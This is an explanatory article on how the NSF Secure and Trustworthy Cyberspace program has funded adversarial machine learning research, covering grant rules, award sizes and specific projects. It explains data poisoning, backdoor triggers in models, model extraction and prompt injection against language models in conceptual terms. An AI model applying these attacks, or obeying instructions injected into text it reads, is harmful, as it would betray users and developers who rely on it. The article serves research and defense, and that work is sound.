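# Adversarial machine learning research funded by the NSF Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace program

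## What is SaTC, and what does adversarial machine learning study?

Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC) is the main program through which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds academic research on cybersecurity and privacy. Since the mid-2010s its grants have supported work on adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on machine learning systems and defenses against them. For example, spammers rewrite their messages to get past spam filters, and an attacker might put a sticker on a road sign to make a car's image classifier misread it. In December 2024 NSF renamed the program Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0).

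### How a proposal becomes a grant

Several NSF directorates, each responsible for a group of disciplines, share SaTC. The current solicitation, NSF's *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)*, lists four: Computer and Information Science and Engineering, which supplies the lead program director; Mathematical and Physical Sciences; Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences; and STEM Education. *NSF Releases Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace 2.0 Solicitation* (2024), a briefing from the government-relations firm Lewis-Burke Associates, reports that the Engineering directorate was a partner in earlier rounds but did not join SaTC 2.0.

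Every grant starts from a solicitation, a public document in which NSF describes the proposals it wants, the terms and the available funding. A US university or nonprofit research organization submits the proposal on behalf of a principal investigator, the researcher who will lead the work and answer to NSF for it. Company laboratories did some of the best-known early work in adversarial machine learning, but people whose main job is at a company cannot be principal investigators. They can still write papers with grant holders.

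A program officer, a scientist or engineer on NSF's staff, then chooses outside experts to review the proposal, usually three to ten. Some write reviews on their own, and others meet as a panel to discuss a batch of competing proposals. They judge each proposal on its intellectual merit (what it could add to knowledge) and its broader impacts (what it could do for society). The program officer weighs their advice and recommends to a division director that NSF fund or reject the proposal. If the director agrees, the file goes to a grants officer, who checks the business side and is the only person in the chain who can commit NSF's money. NSF aims to give applicants an answer within six months. It sends them their reviews with the reviewers' names removed and otherwise keeps the reviews confidential. Outsiders can therefore look up the grants NSF made on adversarial machine learning, but they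 have no comparable list of the proposals it rejected.

NSF has since loosened parts of this process. NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), a memorandum to staff dated December 1, lowered the minimum from three reviews to two and said that program officers would soon be able to recommend an award without a panel discussion, citing a 43-day government shutdown and a smaller workforce. *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review* (Cobb, 2026) reported that by February 2026 NSF had 65 percent as many staff as a year earlier. A week after the memorandum, NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) made the new minimum formal policy, and one of the two reviewers may now be an NSF employee. Some critics think the agency will get worse at picking the best proposals, according to *NSF changes grant review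 requirements* (McKenzie, 2026).

The chain of approval may also have changed. NSF reorganized its leadership in December 2025, and the heads of directorates now report to a chief science officer, according to AERA's *NSF Unveils Reorganization and Updates to Merit Review Criteria* (2026). The division director's step in the SaTC 2.0 solicitation may therefore be out of date. A White House budget office proposal would also give political appointees the power to approve grants. NSF planned to align its own rules with the proposal but dropped the plan for now, van Deelen reported in November in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (2026). Most SaTC grants on adversarial machine learning went through the older process.

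### Award types and their ceilings

For most of its history, SaTC sorted research grants by size. A Small grant suits one or two investigators with at least one student or postdoctoral researcher, and a Medium grant suits a somewhat larger team. NSF has revised the larger classes much more often than these two. An early solicitation had a Frontier class for grants from $1,200,001, just above Medium, to $10 million. In 2014 NSF replaced it with a Large class. NSF brought Frontier back in 2017, in the edition of *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)* numbered NSF 17-576, but with a floor of $5 million, so a project that needed $3 million had no class to apply in that year. Large returned in a later edition, NSF 21-500, with a ceiling of $3 million.

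In NSF 22-517, the next edition of the *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)* solicitation, NSF raised the budget limit for Small projects from $500,000 to $600,000 and stopped accepting Large proposals for fiscal years 2022 and 2023. SaTC 2.0 then merged the research classes into one, called RES, with a limit of $1.2 million.

| Award type | Most NSF will pay | Longest term | Solicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
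| Small | $500,000 | 3 years | NSF 17-576 |
| Small, after the increase | $600,000 | 3 years | NSF 22-517 |
| Medium | $1.2 million | 4 years | NSF 22-517 |
| Large | $3 million | 5 years | NSF 21-500 |
| Frontier | $10 million (at least $5 million) | 5 years | NSF 17-576 |
| RES, in SaTC 2.0 | $1.2 million | 4 years | NSF 25-515 |

SaTC 2.0 uses the old $600,000 ceiling for Small projects as a threshold for extra requirements. Above that amount, a team with more than one principal investigator must explain how its members will work together, and computing departments must add a plan for widening participation in the field. The current terms don't allow for a center on the scale of a Frontier award. The program also has a class for education projects, but NSF stopped accepting those in July 2025 and kept only the research side open.

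CAREER awards, which are five-year grants for faculty early in their careers, do not belong to these classes. They have their own solicitation, which sets a minimum award ($400,000 in most directorates), whereas SaTC sets a maximum. The NSF program that takes the proposal funds the award. Either SaTC or a machine learning program elsewhere in NSF can therefore fund a CAREER award for work on attacks against neural networks, and the word CAREER in a paper's acknowledgements does not show which program paid.

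### Where the attacker acts

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, or stop signs and speed limit signs. Its developers train it on many labeled examples, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its outputs mostly match the labels. People then use it on new inputs. An attacker can interfere during training or use, or can send inputs to the trained classifier and study its outputs. Researchers describe each case with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Much of the disagreement in the field is about threat models, since a defense that works against an attacker who cannot see the weights may fail against one who can.

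In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts some of the training data so that the resulting model makes errors the attacker wants. Spam filters are an easy target because they learn from mail that strangers send. In their 2008 paper *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Blaine Nelson and colleagues showed how to poison a filter called SpamBayes. The attacker sends spam containing many ordinary words. When the user marks it as spam, the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and begins to block legitimate mail. An attacker who controlled 1 percent of the training messages could make the filter useless.

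A victim of that attack soon notices it, but a backdoor is harder to spot because it affects the model's behavior only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. In their 2017 paper *BadNets*, Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg built a traffic sign classifier that read ordinary signs about as accurately as a clean model but mistook a stop sign with a small sticker on it for a speed limit sign. Testing such a model on normal photographs doesn't reveal the backdoor. The attacker can plant it by poisoning the training data, or by tampering with the model directly if the victim pays an outside company to train the model or downloads one that is already trained.

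An attacker can create an adversarial example without access to the model's training. The attacker takes an input that a trained model classifies correctly and alters it, often so slightly that a person would not notice, until the model misclassifies it. For a model f and an input x, the attacker looks for a change δ, no larger than some limit ε, such that f(x + δ) differs from f(x).

A linear classifier is the simplest example of why such small changes can work. It multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds up the results and decides by the sign of the total. Suppose there are 1,000 weights, each 0.1 or −0.1, and some input gets a score of +5. The attacker may change each number in the input by at most 0.06. The best attack lowers each number whose weight is positive and raises each number whose weight is negative, so every change lowers the score. Each change lowers it by 0.06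 × 0.1 = 0.006, so all 1,000 together lower it by 6, from +5 to −1, which flips the decision.

The attack moves the score this far mainly because there are so many coordinates. With ten weights of the same size, the same attack would move the score by only 0.06. The attacker must also choose the sign of each change. If the 1,000 changes of 0.06 had random signs, their effects would mostly cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.2. A model can therefore withstand ordinary noise and still fail against a deliberate change of the same size. A deep network passes its input through many layers of such sums with nonlinear steps between them, so it has no single list of weights for an attacker to use. But close to any one input it often acts much like a linear classifier. An attacker who knows the parameters can compute the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the score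 changes with each coordinate, and use it in place of the weights.

An attacker who does not know a model's weights may still be able to copy its parameters or its function by querying it, which is called model extraction. Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) that this can take few queries. Some online services return a probability with each answer. For logistic regression, a common linear classifier, a simple formula converts that probability back into the model's linear score, so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. A model with 1,000 weights and one constant term has 1,001 unknowns, and 1,001 well-chosen queries recover all of them. The copy has commercial value, and the attacker can also use it to find adversarial examples in private before using them on the original. Extraction is slower but still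 possible when a service returns only the label, because each query reveals less.

### Certified robustness

Most defenses against adversarial examples rest on trials in which the defenders attack their own model and report that the attacks fail. A stronger or better-aimed attack may still succeed. Certified robustness is a proof that no change to an input within a stated size can alter the model's output. For the linear classifier above, the proof takes one division. If the score is 5 and the weights add up to 100, no change of less than 5 / 100 = 0.05 per coordinate can flip the decision. Finding the exact limit for a large neural network takes far too much computation, so researchers have looked for looser guarantees that are practical to compute.

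Randomized smoothing is one of the most widely used. It wraps a new classifier around an existing one. Given an input, it makes many copies, adds random noise to each, runs the existing classifier on all of them and returns the class that wins the most votes. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, that the winning class cannot change as long as the attacker's change to the input is shorter than

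R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise added to each coordinate, and p is a lower bound on the probability that the existing classifier picks the winning class on a noisy copy. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve, which gives the share of the curve below a given point. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, gives the point for a given share. About 90 percent of the curve lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed radius R is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

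Shifting the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. An attacker wants the shifted cloud to land mostly where the existing classifier gives a different answer, and the proof of the formula assumes the worst possible layout of those regions, a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Even then, a shift of length 0.3 only cuts the winning class's share from 90 percent to about 75 percent. The share falls to one half, where another class could take over, at a shift of 0.64.

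The guarantee covers only small changes to the image. R measures the length of a change as a straight-line distance over all coordinates, and a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 coordinates. If a change of length 0.64 is spread evenly over all of them, each changes by less than half of one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. A sticker or a slight rotation usually changes the picture by far more than that, so the proof does not cover it. The proof also does not show that the answer is right, since a smoothed classifier can give the same wrong label everywhere within the radius, and it offers no protection if someone has poisoned the training data. In practice, the defender has to estimate p from a sample, which Cohen and colleagues set at 100,000 noisy copies per image, and accept a small chance (0.1 percent in their experiments) that the estimate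 is too high. Stronger noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also lowers p by making the copies harder to classify.

### The field around 2013 to 2016

Security researchers had studied attacks on learned spam and malware filters for about a decade before anyone studied them on deep networks. *Adversarial Classification* (2004), by Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an opponent who adapts to it. In 2013, *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, by Battista Biggio and colleagues, used gradients to work out what to add to a malicious PDF file so that a detector would pass it. That December, *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, reported much the same weakness in image recognition, where few people had been thinking about attackers. It showed that changes too small to see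 could make a deep network mislabel a picture, and that the same altered picture often fooled a second network trained separately. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy, argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly, and introduced an attack that needs only one gradient computation. This made adversarial examples quick to produce, and many more people began to study them. In 2016, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues brought the two lines of work together in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They queried an image classifier that a company hosted online, trained a substitute on the labels it returned, and fooled the original with adversarial examples made on the substitute. By the end of 2016, there were methods for proving that a network resists such attacks, but they did not scale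 to large networks.

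## How did attacks on machine learning enter the program's terms?

NSF first named attacks on machine learning in a SaTC solicitation in 2019. Research on such attacks had been growing quickly for about five years, and SaTC was already paying for some of it, including a large center that it began funding in 2018. SaTC could fund these projects before 2019 because NSF lists research topics only as examples. Still, the topics show applicants what NSF expects to receive, and program officers use the labels applicants choose to find suitable reviewers.

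The first two digits of a solicitation's number give the fiscal year in which NSF issued it. Federal fiscal years start in October, so the December 2024 solicitation is numbered NSF 25-515.

### The topics, 2014 to 2024

The 2014 and 2015 solicitations, NSF 14-599 and NSF 15-575, describe in broad terms the research NSF wanted and do not mention attacks on machine learning. Both warn of an intelligent adversary who "learns, evolves, and co-evolves" to defeat protections, but the warning is about computer systems in general. In 2015 NSF also began asking applicants to label each proposal with one or two of 24 topic areas, so that it could go to a panel that knew the subject. The list did not include machine learning, so someone who wanted to study poisoned spam filters would probably have chosen "data science" or "intrusion detection".

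A year later, in NSF 16-580, NSF wrote a short description of each topic. It mentioned machine learning under data science, but only as a tool for "the detection of adversarial and harmful behavior". Under intrusion detection, NSF asked for ways to detect attacks on "datasets, algorithms, software". Poisoning training data is an attack on a dataset, so an applicant could have argued that the topic covered work on detecting it, though NSF did not say so explicitly.

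In the next edition, NSF 17-576, NSF rewrote the data science topic around "data analytics techniques" for assessing systems and human behavior, and removed the words "machine learning" from it. The topic stayed almost the same in the following edition, NSF 18-572. None of the five editions from 2014 to 2018 names an attack on a learned model.

In NSF 19-603, NSF replaced this topic with a much longer one called "Data Science, Machine Learning (ML), and Artificial Intelligence (AI)". The new topic still covers the use of data to detect threats but adds "robustness and risks of the methods themselves". NSF grouped the threats into those that arise in training, such as data poisoning; in deployment, such as "adversarial instances" (another name for adversarial examples); and in reuse. The topic does not use the word "backdoor", though "reuse" would cover a backdoor in a downloaded model.

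The same topic lists model inversion, which usually means reconstructing training data from a model's outputs. NSF also applied the term to "model structure", which covers model extraction. It also asked for formal methods of verifying individual classification decisions, which fits certified robustness. NSF thus opened the program to every main branch of the field in a single revision. It gave no reason for the change, citing only "additional information" about several topics, including data science, in the notes at the front of the solicitation.

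Later changes were smaller. NSF 21-500 added membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. NSF 22-517 kept the phrase "adversarial ML threats" but cut the examples of poisoning and adversarial instances, perhaps because applicants no longer needed them. In NSF 24-504, NSF added generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content, and asked for research on using these systems to improve security, on the dangers they pose to security, and on their own security. Only the last of these is adversarial machine learning. A typical problem is a prompt that gets a chatbot to ignore its rules.

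NSF 24-504 listed 16 detailed topics, one of them on data science and AI. The SaTC 2.0 solicitation, NSF 25-515, lists five broad topics, including "Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence". The first example under that topic is "adversarial machine learning and other attacks on AI systems themselves". The others are attackers' use of AI, machine learning that protects privacy, and the use of AI to predict, detect and respond to attacks.

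NSF says several documents shaped the new program. They include federal strategies for cybersecurity, privacy and AI, and the *Secure and Trustworthy Computing 2.0 Vision Statement* (2023), which researchers in the field wrote as a roadmap for the next decade of work on security and privacy. NSF does not trace the AI topic to any one of these documents, so it is unclear how much the researchers influenced the new wording.

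### The threat model and the rule on offensive research

NSF also tells applicants what to include in a proposal and what kinds of work it does not want. Two of these rules matter a great deal to adversarial machine learning.

| Solicitation | Threat model | Research that is primarily offensive |
|---|---|---|
| NSF 14-599 | Expected only for cyber-physical systems, such as power grids | No rule in the program description |
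| NSF 15-575 | Expected in technical proposals | No rule in the program description |
| NSF 16-580 and NSF 17-576 | Expected "when appropriate" | Discouraged if it could harm existing infrastructure |
| NSF 18-572 and NSF 19-603 | Expected in all proposals, "if appropriate" | Same |
| NSF 21-500 | All proposals should describe a threat model or a specific risk | Discouraged when it would harm existing infrastructure |
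| NSF 22-517 and NSF 24-504 | Same | Also discouraged if it conflicts with ethical, legal or diplomatic concerns |
| NSF 25-515 | Research proposals should describe a specific risk, malicious intent, or a threat scenario or model | Out of scope |

In 2015 NSF asked for a threat model without any qualifier, but only in proposals about technical systems. It added a qualifier in 2016, then removed it in NSF 21-500 and extended the request to every proposal. The request still says "should". NSF returns some proposals without review for faults such as exceeding the budget limit, but a missing threat model is not on that list. An applicant who leaves it out is more likely to lose points with reviewers than to have the proposal returned.

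Since NSF 21-500, applicants have been able to describe a "specific risk" instead of a threat model. This helps with privacy research, where a model may leak personal data without anyone trying to steal it. NSF still expects the work to be about security, privacy or trust, so not all research on unreliable models qualifies.

### What the security framing lets in

NSF prefers general principles to repairs. In NSF 18-572 it began to discourage proposals about "a sole vulnerability or device" that do not advance security science, and in NSF 21-500 it added "quick fixes". Under these terms, a plan to explain why a whole class of models fails, and to test the explanation on several of them, would do better than a plan to patch one company's face recognition software. In SaTC 2.0, NSF keeps this preference and says results should hold up against "strong, adaptive attackers", who know about the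 defense and design their attacks to get around it.

In NSF 25-515, NSF also advises applicants to consider other programs if their main contribution is to reliability or resilience in general and involves no "malicious or deceptive threats". It suggests the core computing programs, Formal Methods in the Field, and Cyber-Physical Systems. Robotics projects with nothing new in security may belong in a robotics program.

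If someone puts a sticker on a stop sign to make a car's image classifier misread it, a project on the problem fits SaTC. If snow causes the same error, the project probably belongs elsewhere, even if it would use the same network, the same photographs and some of the same mathematics. An attacker's involvement isn't enough to qualify a project, because NSF also points projects on well-understood security problems in a particular domain toward that domain's own programs. A project on a hospital system that needs only a standard defense, for instance, might be a better match for NSF's health program.

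### Can researchers attack models under these rules?

The rule on offensive research is harder to apply to adversarial machine learning, because researchers test defenses by attacking them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, describes attacks on 13 defenses that had appeared at leading machine learning conferences. The inventors had already tried adaptive attacks on their own defenses, but Tramèr and colleagues designed a new attack for each one and got around all 13. The paper offers no new defense, but without such research people would have kept trusting defenses that did not work.

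The wording used from 2016 to 2019 was unlikely to count against a project like this. NSF discouraged primarily offensive research if it "could be harmful to the operation of existing cyberinfrastructure", and breaking a research prototype on a laboratory computer does not do that. It was less clear whether the wording applied to attacks on commercial services. Researchers who copy a company's model by querying it may hurt the company's business, but the service keeps running.

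SaTC 2.0 also broadened the rule, which previously had harm as a condition. NSF now puts proposals that "focus primarily on the design, development, or use of offensive techniques" out of scope, "especially" if the work may harm existing infrastructure or conflict with ethical, legal or diplomatic concerns. A proposal that is mainly about attacks can therefore be out of scope even if the attacks are harmless.

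A strict reading of this is hard to reconcile with the rest of the document. NSF lists attacks on AI systems as a topic of interest and wants results that survive adaptive attackers, and nobody can check such a result without building the attacks. The word "primarily" probably leaves room for this work. NSF also asks applicants to discuss evaluation and countermeasures where appropriate, so a team that develops attacks to measure or improve defenses can make a good case that its work is in scope, and a stronger one than a team that plans to stop once the attack succeeds. The program description does not define how much attack work is too much, so program officers and reviewers must decide.

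### Is an attacker the right starting point?

A claim that a classifier is robust can be tested only if it comes with a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows and may do. For example, researchers might claim that an attacker who knows the weights and may change each pixel by at most 3 percent cannot push accuracy below 50 percent. A single attack that does so would refute the claim. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued for precise claims of this kind in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defenses. They also advised researchers to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, since a defense that depends on secrecy fails once attackers learn the secret.

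Critics reply that a precise threat model can still be unrealistic. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued that most papers on defenses had studied abstract games unrelated to any specific security concern. Many of these papers allowed the attacker only changes too small to see, but someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can simply knock the sign over. Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues similarly found in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023) that people who attack machine learning systems in practice mostly use simple tactics, and that companies' security staff have therefore given academic defenses low priority.

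Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers to describe attackers' goals and abilities more fully, and Apruzzese and colleagues wanted threat models to account for what an attack costs. They were therefore criticizing how researchers have met a requirement like NSF's more than the requirement itself. NSF asks for a "clear and concise" description but not for evidence that anyone would carry out the attack, so a proposal about invisible changes to photographs can meet the requirement as easily as one about the tricks that scammers use.

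Small changes still have some value as a minimum test. An attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones, so a model that fails against small changes is not safe from that attacker either. But passing the test is little evidence that a model can withstand larger changes.

The other main objection is that models also fail when nobody attacks them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, set out a research program on accidents, meaning unintended harmful behavior. One of its problems was how systems behave in conditions unlike those they were trained on. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, introduced a test for image classifiers that applies 15 kinds of damage to images, including blur, snow and fog, each at five levels of severity. The test involves no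 attacker, so SaTC is not the obvious place to fund work on improving the results.

Carlini and colleagues answered this objection by arguing that random testing can easily miss a rare failure. If a determined adversary searches for failures and can't find any, a failure is unlikely to occur by chance. Someone who worries only about accidents can therefore still learn from an attack.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), by Nic Ford and colleagues, supports this view with geometry much like that behind randomized smoothing. Take a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each coordinate. Suppose the classifier gets 1 percent of the noisy copies wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, its distance from the original photograph is

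d = σ · Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23.

The noise typically has a length of about 39, because it adds up over roughly 150,000 coordinates. The nearest error is therefore more than 160 times closer than a typical noisy copy. Ford and colleagues found that the errors attacks turned up in real classifiers lay at roughly the distance this calculation predicts. A model that makes even a few mistakes in random noise should therefore have adversarial examples close by, and removing them requires making such mistakes extremely rare. For this kind of noise, accidental errors and attacks are largely the same problem, which NSF divides by separating malice from mere unreliability.

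But robustness to an adversary does not guarantee robustness to every ordinary change. For *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Rohan Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. Some conditions used artificial changes, such as added noise and adversarial perturbations. Others used new photographs that differed naturally from the training images, for example because they were collected at another time or by another method. Models that did better on the artificial changes often did little or no better on the natural ones. The adversary in Carlini and colleagues' argument can search only among the changes the threat model allows, and those small alterations to an existing photograph do not include a new photograph taken somewhere else. A funder that wants models to cope with new conditions therefore also has to fund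 research on natural changes.

### A program that did not require an attacker

In 2023, NSF ran a separate program, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with the private funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. NSF asked for systems built on machine learning whose safety researchers could establish with high confidence, whether or not anyone was trying to make them fail. It noted in the solicitation that a fixed set of test examples gives only limited assurance once a system meets conditions nobody has seen before.

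Proving a system safe for every input may be impossible, so NSF suggested testing it in "realistic (yet appropriately pessimistic)" environments. It also wanted ways to monitor systems in use for unexpected hazards and strange behavior, and to inspect a model's internals for problems that outside testing would miss. A project on snow-covered stop signs would fit these terms well.

Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was at least as strict as SaTC about evidence. Applicants had to specify their safety guarantees clearly and precisely, and support them with analysis and experiments or with mathematical proof. Both programs required researchers to state the conditions under which a system should keep working. In SaTC those conditions come mainly from possible attacks, while in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems they could come from anything the system might encounter in use.

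## Which projects and people were funded, and did the funding grow?

By 2016 SaTC was funding research on attacks against machine learning, starting with a grant of just under $500,000 to a University of Virginia team. Two years later it committed almost $10 million to a six-university center, and in 2025 it began a project on attacks against language models. It is less clear that this research has grown as a share of the program. SaTC now expects to spend less on new awards than it did in 2014, and a published estimate of NSF's spending on robust AI shows no trend from 2018 to 2022.

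Most SaTC grants can be identified by their titles, which begin with "SaTC" or, in older grants, "TWC", short for Trustworthy Computing, a category within the program. The letters CNS in an award number stand for Computer and Network Systems, an NSF division that also handles grants from other programs, so they don't by themselves identify a SaTC grant. CAREER titles usually name no program, so those grants need more checking.

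### The first grants, 2016 to 2018

The Virginia grant, CNS-1619098, ran from September 2016 to August 2019. NSF put its value at $494,884, close to the $500,000 limit for a Small project. The University of Virginia's *Automatic Techniques for Evaluating and Hardening Machine Learning Classifiers* lists Yanjun Qi as principal investigator and David Evans and Westley Weimer as co-investigators.

The team wanted to tell designers of malware and intrusion detectors how well their systems would resist attack before real attackers found out. It planned to simulate an attacker with an evolutionary search, which makes many variants of an input, keeps the ones that come closest to fooling the classifier, and varies those again. In the second half of the project, which was about defense, the classifier and the simulated attacker would improve in response to each other, and the classifier would include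 some randomness.

SaTC funded a more theoretical project, *Towards Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology through a Small grant that ran from August 2018 to July 2021. The researchers wanted to find out what security is possible under a given threat model. They also planned to study the strengths and limits of adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to classify them correctly. Adversarial training was already the main way to produce robust models.

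The MIT team's third aim was to design networks that could be proven robust. One idea was to use fewer nonlinear steps, since each one makes the proof harder. The researchers also planned public competitions in which outsiders would try to break their models.

In 2018, NSF also funded a project by Lujo Bauer and Matt Fredrikson at Carnegie Mellon University (award 1801391) and Michael Reiter at the University of North Carolina (1801494). Their *Better defenses through adversarial learning* describes attacks that must satisfy several constraints at once. Some of these constraints, such as not looking suspicious, are hard to write as a formula, so the team trained a second network to generate the attacks. The team also worked on explaining which features of an input had caused a mistake, starting with face recognition. The Carnegie Mellon award is probably the NSF grant listed elsewhere as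 *Using machine learning to build more resilient and transparent computer systems*, which ran from September 2018 to August 2022.

### The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning

The largest of these grants, a five-year Frontier award of $9.98 million, established the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning in October 2018. Patrick McDaniel of Pennsylvania State University led the Center. Penn State announced the other members as Dan Boneh and Percy Liang of Stanford, Kamalika Chaudhuri of UC San Diego, David Evans of Virginia, Somesh Jha of Wisconsin and Dawn Song of UC Berkeley. Evans was also working on the 2016 Virginia grant. The group included specialists in security, machine learning and statistics.

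The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning had six universities, though some accounts give seven. UC San Diego's *$10M grant from NSF Establishes Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2018) gives six. A nearly identical announcement on UC San Diego's main news site gives seven but names the same six. The Center also listed six beside its award number, 1805310. There were seven investigators, two of them at Stanford, which may explain the mistake.

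NSF divided the research into three directions:

- **Attacks on a model in use.** The Center would look for defenses against adversarial examples and for mathematically grounded ways to measure how robust a model is. It would also study the limits of attacks and what they cost the attacker.
- **Attacks on training.** Here the aim was to measure how well a model withstands corrupted training data, and to develop training methods that an attacker could not easily manipulate.
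- **Wider risks of advanced models.** This covered both the theft of a model by someone who queries it and the abuse of generative models to make fake content.

The Center's remit was somewhat wider than adversarial machine learning because it included fake content, which harms the people who believe it and does not attack a model. The model that generates the content may work exactly as its developers intended. The first two directions and the work on theft are clearly within adversarial machine learning.

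The investigators also promised a free online course, an annual conference, a summer school for students from underrepresented groups and webinars for high school girls. They applied under NSF 17-576, so SaTC's largest known commitment to the subject came before the program's terms changed in 2019.

NSF announced the Center as the headline award in a $78.2 million portfolio of more than 225 new SaTC projects. If that total includes the Center's full award, the Center accounted for about 13 percent of it and the other projects averaged about $300,000 each. But NSF often pays large grants in installments, and if the total counted only first installments, the Center's share was smaller. For Penn State's award, NSF listed $2,954,421 for fiscal 2018 and, in a later entry titled *End-to-End Trustworthiness of Machine-Learning Systems*, $4,971,520 over the life of the project.

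The Center also outlasted its planned five years. Penn State's part ended in October 2023, but NSF's *End-to-end trustworthiness of machine-learning systems* lists a part at Wisconsin, award 2343611, that began in October 2022. NSF later moved the Wisconsin award's end date from September 2024 to September 2026. That award is worth $3,366,846, but McDaniel moved to Wisconsin in 2022, so NSF may have transferred part of the original award there. Adding the Wisconsin and Penn State sums could therefore count some money twice.

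### CAREER awards and other grants of 2019 to 2022

Ting Wang's CAREER award at Penn State, *Trustworthy Machine Learning from Untrusted Models*, ran from August 2019 to December 2023 and funded research on backdoors in the ready-made models that developers often build on. Wang planned to learn what conditions a backdoor attack needs and what patterns it leaves behind, then build tools to detect a backdoor, identify its trigger and repair the model. Wang also wanted a single theory to cover both backdoored models and adversarial examples.

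There is good but indirect evidence that SaTC paid for this award: Wang presented it at the program's meeting for investigators in June 2022. CPS-VO, a website that hosts material from NSF-funded research, has a list of about 190 projects that seems to come from the same meeting. A few titles on it name other NSF programs, so a place on the list does not prove that SaTC paid. Judging by their titles, about ten of the projects deal mainly with attacks on learned models or defenses against them. Besides the Center, they include these nine:

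| Investigator | Award number | Subject | "SaTC" in the listed title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Chen | 1801751 | Robust machine learning systems | Yes |
| Guofei Gu | 1816497 | Adversarial learning and the interpretation of models | No |
| Hai Phan | 1935928, 1935923 | Adversarial learning combined with privacy guarantees | Yes |
| Ben Zhao | 1949650 | Backdoors as attacks and as defenses | Yes |
| Ting Wang | 1953893 | Backdoors in reused models | No (CAREER) |
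| Fan Yao | 2019536, 2019548 | Attacks that flip bits in a neural network | Yes |
| Yingjie Lao | 2047384 | Hardware vulnerabilities of deep learning systems | No (CAREER) |
| Yi Ren | 2101052 | Secure training of generative models and tracing their output | Yes |
| Yingying Chen | 2114220 | Adversarial sounds that fool connected devices | Yes |

Yao's and Lao's projects concern attacks on a network's weights in memory, which the usual division into attacks during training and attacks during use leaves out. An attacker who can flip the right bits in a computer's memory can change the weights, and so the network's behavior, without altering its training data or inputs.

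Zhao's project also dealt with physical objects. Zhao, Lopes and Zheng (2022) noted in *Hidden Rules in Neural Networks as Attacks and Adversarial Defenses* that backdoors are hard to detect partly because physical triggers vary so much. For example, a defender looking for a yellow square on a photograph may miss a pair of glasses used as a trigger.

Several other grants, including some recent CAREER awards, fund similar research, but it is unclear which NSF program paid for them. Duke University received $400,000 (CNS-1937786) for work on defenses against adversarial examples and lower bounds on the change an attacker needs. Illinois Tech's *Tackling Machine Learning Vulnerabilities with NSF CAREER Award* describes a CAREER award for protecting deep networks against security and privacy attacks. The University of Michigan-Dearborn's *Cybersecurity researcher Birhanu Eshete scores prestigious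 NSF CAREER award* describes Eshete's, which runs through 2028 and funds work on tracing how a model reaches its decisions.

Xiaorui Liu's CAREER award at North Carolina State University, *Robust Machine Learning in the Realistic Open World* (award 2443182), began in July 2025 with an expected total of $599,991. Its abstract is explicitly about security attacks, but NSF lists it under Information Integration and Informatics, a program on data and information systems. The award would therefore appear in a count of all NSF grants on adversarial machine learning but not in a count of SaTC grants.

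### Grants on language models and shared models, 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, SaTC began funding *Securing LLMs against Prompt Injection Attacks*, a four-year project at Penn State and Duke. Applications built on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, often put outside text, such as a web page, into the same prompt as the developer's instructions. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in the outside text, and the model follows it.

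The investigators compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and a poorly written program runs it. Both attacks work because the system mixes instructions with data. The team plans to prevent and detect prompt injection, trace attacks to their source, and release its tools with a tutorial. NSF lists one of the project's awards, number 2450935, at up to $220,000. The award's title uses the label "SaTC: CORE: Medium", so the team probably applied before SaTC 2.0 replaced the old classes.

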